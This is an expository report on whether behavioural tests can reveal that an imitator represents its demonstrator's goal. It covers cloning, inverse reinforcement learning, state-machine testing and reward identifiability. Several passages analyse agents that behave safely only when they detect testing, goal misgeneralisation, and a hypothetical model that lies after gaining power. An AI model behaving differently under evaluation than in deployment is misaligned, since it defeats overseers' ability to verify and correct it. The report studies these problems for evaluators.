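# Can behavioural tests show that an imitator represents its demonstrator's objective?

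## The question, and a small example

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from recordings of an agent that can already do it. The agent, usually a person but sometimes another program, is the *demonstrator*, and the system that learns to reproduce its actions is the *imitator*. ALVINN, a road-following project at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, was one of the earliest successes. It drove a vehicle across North America using a small neural network. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes this network, which had an input image of 30 by 32 pixels, a single hidden layer of five units, and 30 outputs.

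A human driver steers to achieve goals such as staying on the road and getting home. ALVINN's five hidden units are unlikely to have represented such goals, and it probably didn't need them, since a good enough mapping from road images to steering is sufficient. Larger imitators are harder to judge. One that copies goal-directed behaviour well across many situations might contain something that functions as the demonstrator's goal, or it might contain only a very good set of habits. The question is whether any number of behavioural tests can show which.

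Three terms need defining to make the question clear. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every situation. It specifies what a system does but not how the system works it out. An *objective* is a ranking of outcomes that an agent's choices serve, and a reward function expresses that ranking in numbers. A *represented objective* is an internal state that stands for the ranking and that the system uses to choose actions. A system therefore lacks a represented objective if the only internal state that tracks the ranking never affects its choices, or if its choices happen to serve a ranking that it does not store.

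### Copying actions and inferring rewards

The simplest way to train an imitator is *behavioural cloning*, which treats copying as supervised learning, meaning learning from examples that come with the right answer attached. The example is a situation, and the right answer is whatever the demonstrator did in it. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, break the procedure into four steps. Collect pairs of situations $x_i$ and actions $u_i$ from the demonstrator. Choose a form for the policy $\pi_\theta$, for instance a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Choose a loss function $L$, which measures how far the policy's action lies from the demonstrator's. Then adjust $\theta$ to make the total loss as small as possible:

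$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(\pi_\theta(x_i),\, u_i\big)$$

No term in that sum refers to what the actions were for.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the purpose instead. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives rewards and works out by trial and error a policy that collects as much of them as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the reverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000): given behaviour that one takes to be optimal, find the reward function it optimises. The imitator then computes a policy of its own by maximising the expected total

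$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(x_t, u_t)\Big]$$

where $R$ is the inferred reward and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This second stage has a price. Cloning needs only the recordings, whereas inverse reinforcement learning, according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), also assumes that the imitator can act in the environment while it optimises the reward.

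Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. Cloning might teach it to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited. With inverse reinforcement learning, the robot looks for what the expert's routes have in common, such as higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and can then pick new routes with the same features. Similarly, Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that can plan its steps on different terrain using a learned reward for stable footholds. Ng and Russell therefore describe the reward function, in a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". But Osa and colleagues note that for many tasks of grasping and moving objects, the reward is hard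 to recover and the demonstrated movements are easier to learn directly.

The two names describe training procedures, which do not fully determine what the trained system is like. Inverse reinforcement learning produces an explicit reward function that an engineer can read, although the policy then trained on that reward is a separate object and may run without using it. Cloning produces no explicit reward function, but nothing in the cloning loss rules out that a network learns an internal representation of the demonstrator's objective because this is a good way to match the demonstrator's actions. Whether a cloned imitator has done so is an open question for each system.

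### Cheese on a five-by-five grid

In a small example, a demonstrator and a piece of cheese occupy different cells of a five-by-five grid with no walls. The demonstrator's objective is to reach the cheese, and sooner is better. The move that reaches the cheese earns a reward of 1, every other move earns 0, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. Arriving on the fourth move is then worth $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, and arriving on the sixth is worth only $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, so the demonstrator takes a shortest path. It also habitually makes all its horizontal moves before any vertical ones. If the cheese is two columns to the right and one row up, it goes right, right, up.

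The cheese can lie on any of 25 cells and the demonstrator can start on any of the other 24, which makes 600 situations. In 500 of them the cheese is in a different column from the demonstrator, which moves left or right. In the other 100 they share a column, and the demonstrator moves up or down. In 400 of the 600 situations the cheese is in both a different row and a different column, so a horizontal or a vertical move could begin a shortest path. The objective alone doesn't determine the move in those situations, and the demonstrator goes horizontally out of habit.

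Researchers use tasks much like this one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) has a mouse looking for cheese in a small maze, where any shortest path counts as optimal. This report adds the horizontal-first habit so that every situation has exactly one right answer.

Now consider three imitators, all of which give that right answer in all 600 situations.

The *table* has 600 rows. Each row pairs a complete picture of the grid with a move. To act, the imitator finds the row that matches the current picture and makes that row's move.

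The *rule* only compares two pairs of numbers. If the cheese's column is to the left or right of the agent's, the agent moves in that direction. If the columns match, the rule compares the rows in the same way, and the agent moves up or down. This is a *general reactive policy*, one that handles new situations correctly by direct rules from situation to action, without consulting a stored ranking of outcomes. The same comparisons would work on a grid of a thousand by a thousand cells, where the table would need about a trillion rows.

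The *planner* stores a value for each thing a cell can hold: 1 for cheese, 0 for nothing. It searches outwards from the agent's cell, through every cell it can enter, until it has a shortest path to the cell with the highest value. Then it makes the first move of that path. If there are several shortest paths, it takes one that begins horizontally if there is one. Its stored values are a represented objective because they stand for a ranking of outcomes and the planner uses them to choose.

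All three have a cloning loss of zero on the full set of 600. No amount of watching them on the open grid would reveal a difference.

### Why the difference matters

In this test, the agent starts at the left end of the middle row, the cheese is at the right end, and a wall blocks the cell halfway between them. On the open grid, the agent reached the cheese in four moves to the right. The table now outputs nothing, because none of its 600 pictures contains a wall. The rule moves the agent one cell to the right and then repeatedly into the wall, because the cheese is still in a column further right. The planner finds a way round in six moves, provided its search skips blocked cells, a check that made no difference on the open grid. A planner built without that check would plot a path through the wall and get stuck in the same place as the rule, even though it has stored values.

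Or leave the grid open and let the cheese go bad. If someone lowers the planner's stored value for cheese from 1 to −1, every empty cell ranks above the cheese and the planner stops heading for it. One number has changed. The table and the rule contain no such number, and both go on walking to the bad cheese until someone rewrites the rows or the comparisons. (If the news never reaches the planner's stored value, the planner walks there too.)

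Larger learned systems produce similar surprises. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an experiment with agents that learned by reward, not by imitation, in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the experimenters moved the cheese to random places, the agents ignored it and went to the corner, though they could still find their way through a maze. This pattern, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition from reinforcement learning to any kind of learning. It also lists a case closer to the present subject, in which the designers intended an agent to visit rewarding points but its goal became imitating the demonstration. A user who wants to know what an imitator will do in conditions that nobody demonstrated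 therefore has a practical reason to care what it represents internally.

Ordinary test scores are a poor guide to whether an imitator represents its demonstrator's objective. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026) observe in *Beyond Mimicry* that an agent with 90% accuracy may be replaying recorded paths in familiar settings and failing badly in new ones, or it may have a robust grasp of the task and slip occasionally.

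### Three gaps

Suppose an examiner receives one of the three grid imitators in a sealed box. She can set up grids and watch its moves. She wants to conclude that the imitator represents an objective and that this objective is the demonstrator's. There are three separate gaps between what she observes and that conclusion.

One gap is between *finite tests and the whole policy*. On the open grid she can close it by running all 600 situations, which is why the example is so small. If walls are allowed, each of the 23 cells that hold neither agent nor cheese may be free or blocked, and the number of situations rises from 600 to about five billion, though in some of them the agent cannot reach the cheese. For ALVINN's 960 pixels, there are around $10^{289}$ possible images even if each pixel can only be black or white. She will have tested only a sample of the situations the policy covers. Two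 systems are *behaviourally equivalent* if they act alike in every situation, tested or not. The table, the rule and the planner are therefore behaviourally equivalent if the 600 open grids are all the situations there are, but not if walled grids count too.

Even if she knew the whole policy, she could not be sure which objective it serves. The moves all fit an agent that ranks being at the cheese above everything else, but as Gammelli and colleagues note, more than one reward function can make the same policy optimal. In the grid, she also can't tell from the moves alone whether the demonstrator goes horizontally first out of habit, as stipulated above, or because it cares about doing so.

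The remaining gap is between the policy and the mechanism that computes it. The three imitators illustrate this gap, since they share one policy over the 600 situations but compute it in three ways. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) builds this distinction into its definition of an optimiser, which is a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Under this definition, being an optimiser is a matter of internal structure, not input-output behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in but does not search for ways to do so. The paper therefore separates the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise from the objective that the system actively uses. The planner has both, whereas the rule appears,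 rather convincingly, to optimise an objective but has nothing inside it that ranks outcomes.

The last two gaps are separate. The examiner might be certain that the moves serve the goal of reaching the cheese and still not know whether the box holds a rule or a planner. If the manufacturer told her that it holds a planner, she might still not know whether the planner assigns value only to reaching the cheese or also to how it gets there. Current research has begun to collect both behavioural and internal evidence on a single system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines an agent that uses the language model GPT-OSS-20B to navigate a grid world. It studies the agent's moves and also uses *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train to read a given quantity from a network's internal activity.

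## From a finite set of tests to the whole policy

The examiner has the sealed box and the open five-by-five grid. She tries 100 of the 600 situations, and each time the box makes the demonstrator's move. The other 500 are still open. Each allows four moves, so the number of deterministic policies (those that always make the same move in the same situation) that fit her results is

$$4^{500} \approx 10^{301}$$

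One of these is the demonstrator's policy. Each further test divides the number of remaining policies by four, but after 599 tests four still remain, and three of them differ from the demonstrator's policy on the last grid.

This count has limited significance, because nearly all of the $10^{301}$ policies match the demonstrator on only about a quarter of the untested grids, which is no better than blind guessing. A policy drawn at random from all the possible ones would have had a chance of $4^{-100}$, or about $10^{-60}$, of passing the 100 tests. So the examiner has overwhelming evidence that something other than luck produced the right moves, but she doesn't know what. The rule from the grid example would pass, but so would a table whose maker knew in advance which 100 grids she would use, copied the demonstrator's moves for those, and filled in the other 500 rows at random.

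### Rivals that follow a rule

Perhaps she could throw out the nonsense by considering only policies that follow some tidy rule. An example that the philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1982 shows why this isn't enough. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, "quus":

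$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if both numbers are below 57} \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In that case she should have answered 5. Every sum she has ever done fits both operations.

A version of Kripke's quus for the grid is easy to write: make the demonstrator's move, unless the cheese is in the bottom right corner, in which case go up. The count of $10^{301}$ already included this policy, but Kripke's example shows that some rivals are as orderly as the policy the examiner hoped to confirm. She may reasonably prefer the rule without the exception because it is shorter, but that preference is an assumption she brought to the tests.

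Kripke's sceptic goes on to claim that no fact about the person's past use settles which operation she meant. The examiner's problem is more ordinary, because her box has a definite response to every grid and she could find out what it does with the corner by putting the cheese there. If she picks her 100 grids at random, she will probably test the corner, because the corner exception covers 24 situations and the chance of missing all of them is about 1%. If an exception covers only one situation, she will miss it five times out of six.

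### Boxes with memory

Testing all 600 situations establishes the box's whole policy only if each move depends only on the current picture of the grid. If the box has memory, its move may also depend on earlier pictures, and there is no limit to the number of sequences she could show it.

Edward F. Moore proved in 1956 that for any finite-state machine and any finite experiment on it, there is a different machine that would have given exactly the same results, although some further experiment could tell the two apart. A finite-state machine has a finite number of internal states, and its current state and latest input together determine its output and next state. Fields (2012) retells the proof in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*. A finite record reveals a finite number of states and transitions between them, which might be the whole machine or part of a larger one whose other states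 the experiment never reached.

A larger machine of this kind combines the grid rule with a counter that goes up by one with every picture. For the first 10,000 pictures the box makes the demonstrator's moves, and after that it always goes left. If the examiner tests it on 10,000 pictures, she finds nothing wrong, even if she covers all 600 situations many times. The counter needs 14 bits of memory. If she extends her run to a million pictures, a 20-bit counter can delay the change until after the run ends.

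The counting argument left a huge but finite number of rivals, which enough tests could reduce to one. If the box may have any amount of memory, no finite number of tests can do that. Fields explains that observation can put a lower bound on a system's number of states, but not an upper bound. For example, a deterministic box that makes two different moves for the same picture must have at least two states. Fields adds that scientists can still build models from what they observe and design new experiments to test them, but the theorem implies that they cannot know any such model is complete.

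### When a finite suite is enough

A finite set of tests can determine the whole policy if there is a known upper limit on the number of states. That limit has to come from somewhere other than the tests, such as the manufacturer.

Suppose the manufacturer guarantees that the box has at most $m$ states, and the examiner can reset it to its starting state at any time. She wants to check it against the demonstrator's policy, which needs no memory. The shortest route to a state never visits the same state twice, so the box can get into any reachable state within $m-1$ pictures. If she runs every possible sequence of $m$ pictures, the box will therefore receive each of the 600 pictures in every state it can reach. If all its moves in these runs are right, its moves will be right on sequences of any length.

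This takes $600^m$ sequences. With one state that means the original 600 tests, and with two states 360,000. With ten states, which fit into four bits of memory, it means about $6 \times 10^{27}$, and running them at a billion per second would take some 190 billion years. Choosing the tests more cleverly would not help her, because ten states are enough for a combination lock, a box that makes the demonstrator's move every time except when the last ten pictures match one particular sequence. There is a possible lock for each of the $6 \times 10^{27}$ sequences, so a suite that catches every lock must contain every sequence somewhere.

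Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, gave a general method for cases where the correct behaviour involves memory, which testers now call the W-method. M. P. Vasilevskii had published on diagnosing faults in automata in *Kibernetika* in 1973. Chow, at Bell Laboratories, wanted to find design errors in control software, such as that of telephone exchanges. He started from a design with $n$ states and an estimate that the correct version has at most $m$ states. The same mathematics applies when the $n$-state machine is a known specification and a sealed box has at most $m$ states. The tests then come from the specification, as follows.

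1. Find a set $P$ of input sequences that together reach every state of the specification and take every transition out of it.
2. Find a *characterisation set* $W$. For any two states of the specification, $W$ contains an input sequence that produces different outputs from them, so it works as an identity check.
3. Allow for extra states by putting up to $m-n$ arbitrary inputs in front of the identity check. If $X$ is the set of all inputs, the result is

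$$Z = W \,\cup\, X \cdot W \,\cup\, \dots \,\cup\, X^{m-n} \cdot W$$

4. Starting from the initial state each time, run every sequence in $P$ followed by every sequence in $Z$, and compare the outputs with the specification.

If the box has no extra states, $W$ is enough. The tests take each transition and then identify the state the box reached, so they confirm how all its states are connected. If there are extra states, $W$ may not be enough, because two of them may give the same responses to it. Chow proves that each additional free input in front of $W$ separates at least one more state from the rest until all $m$ are distinct, so $m-n$ extra inputs suffice. The theorem is that the two machines agree on every input sequence if and only if they agree on this suite. It assumes that both machines are deterministic and take the same inputs, that neither has duplicate or unreachable states,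 and that the estimate of $m$ is right.

The method is practical for small machines. Chow applied it by hand to the design of a graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs. About 400 test sequences, averaging four inputs each, revealed eight errors. For a process control module with five states and four inputs, 48 sequences exposed a subtle error that testers could have missed even if they had exercised every transition. But in these trials Chow assumed that the correct version had no more states than the design. Allowing for one extra state in the graphics language would have increased the number of sequences from about 400 to about 7,600, and allowing for five would have increased it to about 800 million.

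A network that carries 1,000 bits of memory from one step to the next, about as much as 32 ordinary computer numbers, can be in $2^{1000}$ states. This equals $4^{500}$, the $10^{301}$ of the counting argument, but here it is the value of $m$. Even if the box accepted only two inputs, checking it against a memoryless policy would take $2^m$ sequences. Visiting each state once would take $10^{301}$ steps, whereas the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms.

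Networks without memory avoid this problem, but they can have too many possible inputs to test. ALVINN steered from the current image alone, so it had one state, but a complete suite would need a test for each of its $10^{289}$ or more possible images. A language model, which predicts text piece by piece, can use the text so far as its memory. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 pieces.

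A stronger guarantee would help far more than faster testing. Suppose the examiner knew that the box's move depends only on whether the cheese is to the left, to the right or in the same column, and on whether it is above, below or in the same row. Excluding the case where the agent is already on the cheese, there are eight combinations, so eight tests, one for each, would settle all 600 situations. But that conclusion would depend almost entirely on the guarantee, which she can't get by watching moves.

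### What random tests establish

An examiner who can't identify the policy may settle for knowing how often it goes wrong, which takes far fewer tests. Suppose she draws 300 situations independently at random, and the box makes the right move in all of them. If its error rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 4.9% for $p = 1\%$. She can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. This means that if the true rate is 1% or more, her procedure leads to this wrong conclusion less than 5% of the time.

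More generally, $N$ clean tests give an upper limit of about $3/N$ on the error rate, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million tests. The calculation doesn't depend on how many policies exist, how many states the box has or whether it contains a table or a planner. On the open grid, an error rate below 1% means at most five wrong situations out of 600. Trillions of policies still qualify, but they all nearly match the demonstrator's. For a box with memory, each test has to be a complete run from a fresh start, and the limit applies to such runs.

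Her 1% limit on the error rate holds only for the distribution she sampled. If no situation is more than five times as common in use as in testing, the error rate in use is at most five times the rate on the test distribution, so her limit rises to 5%. If a situation could not appear in the tests, as with walls when she tests only open grids, she has no limit for it. Knowing the objective behind the moves might let her predict what the box does when there are walls, but that takes a further inference. Small error rates also add up over many moves. A box that errs on 1% of moves, independently each time, makes at least one mistake in 63% of runs of 100 moves.

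### Policies that respond to signs of testing

Random testing is also unreliable if the system behaves differently in response to signs that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalises this case in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. The paper is about *alignment*, meaning whether an AI system's behaviour conforms to the objectives or norms people intend for it, but its definitions apply to any agent.

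An *evaluation regime* $E$ is a test protocol that covers a finite set $\mathcal{H}_E$ of interaction histories. A *hypothesis* $\theta$ specifies how the agent behaves in every history, tested or not, through a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$, the probability of action $a$ given the history $h$ and a further signal $z$. The agent is *evaluation-aware* if its policy depends on a signal $Z$ that carries some information about the regime, so that $I(Z;E) > 0$, where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much observing one variable reveals about another. A policy that depends on the formatting of test questions meets this definition even if the agent doesn't recognise that it is being tested. A hypothesis is *verifiable* under $E$ if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities for everything the evaluator can record.

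The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour only on the finite set $\mathcal{H}_E$.
- The hypotheses under consideration include some whose policies depend on $z$.
- Two of the hypotheses have policies that coincide on $\mathcal{H}_E$ and diverge elsewhere.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that no behavioural test within the regime can tell those two hypotheses apart. In the proof, the probability of each recorded history is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the policy's responses, averaged over the signal. Since the two policies respond identically throughout the tests, each history is equally likely under both, and no analysis of the data can separate them better than chance.

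This is correct, but the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The proof doesn't need the second assumption, so the result also holds for policies that are not sensitive to testing, such as the corner exception on the grid. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem "illustrative" and says it is not a universal impossibility result, which seems right.

A simulation in the same paper makes the practical danger clearer. An agent has to reach a goal on a ten-by-ten grid with deadly lava. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge, while in deployment they are there only half the time. One simulated agent avoids lava everywhere. Another keeps to the safe path when it detects dense guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Santos-Grueiro ran each for 100,000 episodes in both settings:

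| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoids lava everywhere | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Switches on guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The agent that switches did slightly better in the tests. More of the same tests would not have exposed it, but ten episodes under deployment conditions would have, with a probability of about 99.9%. The evaluator's mistake was to sample the wrong layouts, though in a real system perhaps nobody would know which feature corresponds to the guardrails.

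A corollary of the theorem offers some help. Let $R$ be the setting, test or deployment, each equally likely, and let $Z$ now stand for everything the agent observes. Its actions can depend on the setting only through what it observes, and therefore

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z;R)}$$

where $V$ is the largest difference that the setting can make to the probability of any action or group of actions. If the observations reveal nothing about the setting, $V$ is zero and the agent behaves the same way in both. Measured with natural logarithms, a leak of 0.005 limits the difference to 0.1. An agent that never takes a forbidden action in tests could then take one at most 10% of the time in deployment. A complete giveaway is worth about 0.69, which makes the limit larger than 1 and therefore useless. Evaluators can thus make their tests more informative by making them harder to distinguish from real use.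 But since $Z$ includes the tasks themselves, a new kind of task in deployment counts as a leak too. The requirement is again that the tests sample the conditions of use.

### Can testing ever verify what a model has learned?

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion piece for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues that behavioural tests cannot show which function a language model has learned. People can give a model an unlimited variety of prompts and put it in an unlimited variety of situations, so the number of functions it could have learned is, in Arvan's words, "for all intents and purposes, infinite". Tests cover only a tiny subset of the conditions it may meet. Arvan compares a model that tells the truth with one that tells the truth until it gains power over humanity on 1 January 2026 and then lies. Both fit the same data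 up to that date. The date has now passed, which rules out that function but not the same one with a later date. Arvan concludes that safety testing can give only the illusion of success.

One reply is that a model's capacity is finite. Arvan puts ChatGPT at about 1.75 trillion adjustable parameters. If each takes 16 bits, they can be set in at most $2^{28\text{ trillion}}$ ways, so with the rest of the program fixed, the model can compute at most that many functions. Each function that differs from the right one gives a different output on at least one input. A finite set of tests, with one such input for each wrong function, could therefore rule them all out. But this has little practical use, since the set could need about as many tests as there are functions. A useful bound would have to be far tighter, like the guarantee that reduced the grid to eight tests, and nobody has one for a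 large language model.

The number of misaligned functions consistent with the tests also matters less than Arvan suggests. There are infinitely many, but that doesn't make any of them likely, because training doesn't pick at random from every function that fits. Arvan's argument would apply equally to a pocket calculator, since no finite set of sums can rule out that it computes quus instead of addition. People trust calculators anyway, partly because engineers know how they work. The argument also counts against the article's own remedy, which is policing and social incentives, as with human beings. The evidence that those work comes from a finite number of past cases, all of which are consistent with people being deterred only until next January.

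Statistical guarantees are the better reply, because they don't require anyone to identify the function. Three million tests without a failure support a failure rate below one in a million under the sampled conditions, whatever the model has learned. Such guarantees can also cover some delayed changes of behaviour. A model with fixed parameters can change its behaviour on a certain date only if something in its input indicates the date, and testers can supply a false date. If testers don't know the trigger, they can still hope to include it by drawing their tests from real use.

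But testers cannot sample from some conditions. Arvan points out that no safety test has examined a language model that actually holds power over humanity, for instance through control of critical infrastructure. Researchers can simulate such control, but a model may be able to tell the simulation from the real thing. Arvan is right that passing tests under other conditions, however many, does not establish an upper limit on the failure rate when a model has real power.

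## From the policy to the objective

Suppose the examiner now knows the box's whole policy and has no untested situations left to worry about. She still has to work out which objective the moves serve. Ng and Russell gave the exact condition for this in 2000. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for an environment with $d$ states, where the reward $R$ is a list of $d$ numbers, one for each state. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for $R$ if and only if, for every action $a$ and in every state,

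$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $P_a$ is a $d$ by $d$ table of the chances that action $a$ takes the agent from one state to another. $P_\pi$ is the same kind of table for an agent that follows the policy, so its row for each state comes from the action the policy picks there. $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The inverse abbreviates an infinite sum:

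$$(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R = R + \gamma P_\pi R + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 R + \dots$$

This gives each state's value, the total discounted reward of an agent that starts there and follows the policy forever. Multiplying by $P_\pi$ gives the expected value of the agent's next state if it makes the policy's move. Multiplying by $P_a$ gives the expected value if it makes move $a$ once and then returns to the policy. The condition is therefore that no single departure from the policy raises this expected value.

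A corridor of three cells is small enough to write this out. The agent can go left or right, a push against either end leaves it where it is, and its policy is always to go right. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the inequalities reduce to two:

$$R_3 \ge R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 R_2 + 0.9 R_3 \ge R_1$$

The obvious reward, (0, 0, 1), satisfies both. So does (0, 2/3, 1), for an agent that also likes the middle cell, and (0.8, 0, 1), for an agent that likes the left end but will give it up to stay at the right end permanently. The zero reward, (0, 0, 0), satisfies the condition for every policy in every environment, because both sides of each inequality are then zero.

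One might hope that an agent that makes mistakes would give more away, because the frequency of its mistakes shows how much it cares. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers agents of this kind, which choose better actions more often but not always. Even with unlimited data from one environment, an observer can add the following to the reward without changing the behaviour:

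$$\Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the next state, and $\Phi$ can be any bounded function of the state. Each step adds $\Phi(s)$ to the agent's reward and subtracts the discounted $\Phi(s')$, which the next step adds back. Over a whole run, all these terms cancel except the $\Phi$ of the starting state, which the agent's choices cannot affect.

### Changing the environment

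Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational unidentifiability* concerns only how one writes a reward down. Adding the same number to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, never changes which policy is optimal in any environment. For example, the reward (−5, −3, −2) also fits the corridor, but adding 5 and dividing by 3 turns it into (0, 2/3, 1). Amin and Singh also put constant rewards under this heading, since no experiment can exclude them.

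*Experimental unidentifiability* is more serious. It arises when rewards that really differ make the same policy optimal in the environment where the agent was observed. Testing the agent in a different environment can help tell these rewards apart. If the examiner walls off the right-hand cell of the corridor and starts the agent to the left of the wall, an agent with the reward (0.8, 0, 1) stays at the left end, one with (0, 2/3, 1) goes to the middle, and one with (0, 0, 1) has no reason to prefer either cell.

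She can also measure how much an agent wants something. Suppose the possible outcomes are nothing, a cracker and cheese, worth 0, $r$ and 1 respectively to the agent. For this agent $r$ is 0.3, but she doesn't know that. She lets it choose between a cracker for certain and a gamble that yields cheese with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth $p$ on average, so an optimal agent takes it if $p$ is greater than $r$.

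At $p = 0.5$ the agent gambles, so $r$ is at most 0.5. At 0.25 it takes the cracker, so $r$ is at least 0.25. At 0.375 it gambles again, so $r$ is between 0.25 and 0.375. Each choice halves the range, and after ten choices she knows that $r$ lies between 0.2998 and 0.3008, an interval of width 1/1024. Ten more choices would narrow it to about a millionth.

Amin and Singh build such offers into the environment. In the first stage, the learner pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state forever or move to the other state in the pair and stay there. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, so one environment can test all $d/2$ pairs, and each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state. In the second stage, the agent chooses, in every other state, between staying there and taking a gamble that leads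 to either the best state or the worst. The learner adjusts the odds of all the gambles in parallel by bisection. This determines the reward to within $\epsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1, using $O(\log(d/\epsilon))$ environments. For 25 cells and a precision of 1/1000, about 20 environments are enough: five to find the best cell, five to find the worst and ten for the gambles. A million cells would need about 50.

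Few experimenters can change the environment freely like this, as Amin and Singh acknowledge. When the learner must choose from a fixed set of environments, they propose picking the one guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate rewards. They prove that this takes only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy.

### Later work on choosing environments

How much a demonstration reveals about the demonstrator's reward depends on the environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two gridworlds with the same reward features in different layouts. Demonstrations in one grid leave a strictly larger set of possible rewards than demonstrations in the other, and a reward learned only from the less informative grid can fail in the other.

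In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) chose the layouts deliberately. Their expert walked to the nearest of three goal squares in a maze and avoided lava. In a fixed maze it visited only one goal, so no number of demonstrations could reveal the other two. Their algorithm placed obstacles where its current estimate of the reward was likely to do worst. After three mazes, with two demonstrations in each, it had located all three goals. Randomly generated mazes did not reveal all three, and some were impossible to solve.

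The same paper has a result that should worry anyone who takes successful transfer as a sign of a learned objective. Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested their methods on simulated physical tasks in altered environments where they had never observed the expert. On their scale, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of the expert:

| Method | Maze with new walls | Swimmer with altered body and gravity |
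| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward learned in chosen environments | 71 | 69 |
| Reward learned in random environments | 53 | 53 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 52 | 44 |
| Behavioural cloning | 22 | 130 |

A reward was far more useful than a copied policy in the maze, but the copied policy did better than every learned reward in the swimming task, apparently because the same movements still worked when the physics changed. A cloned swimmer's success under new gravity is therefore poor evidence that anything inside it represents the expert's goal.

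Theoretical work has since reduced the number of environments that a learner needs. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that demonstrations can guarantee a transferable reward without fully identifying it, provided the environments' transition tables are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) cites results that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. This is possible because the experts in these results choose noisily. Such an expert picks the worse of two options more often when their values are closer, so the frequencies show how far apart the values are, whereas a perfectly optimal agent's choices show only which value is greater.

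Villin and colleagues add a rule for choosing the next environment. Their learner first cycles through the available environments, then picks the one that would reveal most about the least certain parts of the reward. They prove that the loss from using the learned reward falls roughly as $1/n$ after $n$ rounds, however many environments are available. In experiments, their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. They assume that the amount of noise in the expert's choices is known. If the expert is less competent than assumed, the guarantee still holds, with an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

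A learner that can't choose its tasks may never find the reward, though this needn't hurt its performance. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) let someone else, possibly an adversary, choose the tasks. A human demonstrates the right policy whenever the learner's proposal falls short by more than $\epsilon$. Their algorithm makes at most $O(d^2 \log(d/\epsilon))$ such mistakes, no matter how many tasks it faces. But if the same task keeps coming up, the learner can keep copying the first demonstration without making another mistake or learning anything more about the reward.

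### A reward that fits need not be stored

Amin and Singh assume that the agent is optimal for some reward, and their method identifies which one. This work doesn't establish that the agent stores that reward, which is what the examiner wants to know. A table could also pass this procedure if its maker knew the tests in advance. It would need only 500 rows, giving the optimal move for each of the 25 cells in each of the 20 environments, and the examiner would recover a reward for it to within 1/1000. That reward would summarise the moves correctly, but it wouldn't be stored or used anywhere in the table.

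The result also depends on which rewards are allowed. Amin and Singh attach rewards to states and require the same reward in every environment. If a reward could also depend on the layout and the move, "1 for the move the box makes in this layout, 0 for any other" would fit any policy. Their method can identify a reward only because they ruled out such rewards in advance.

An agent can violate the assumption of optimality without its choices revealing this. Suppose the agent in the cracker example still values a cracker at 0.3 but treats a chance of $p$ as if it were $p^2$. It then gambles only if $p^2$ is above 0.3, which means $p$ above 0.548. From ten choices, the examiner estimates $r$ to three decimal places, but gets about 0.548 instead of 0.3. All ten choices are consistent with an optimal agent that values a cracker nearly twice as much as this one does.

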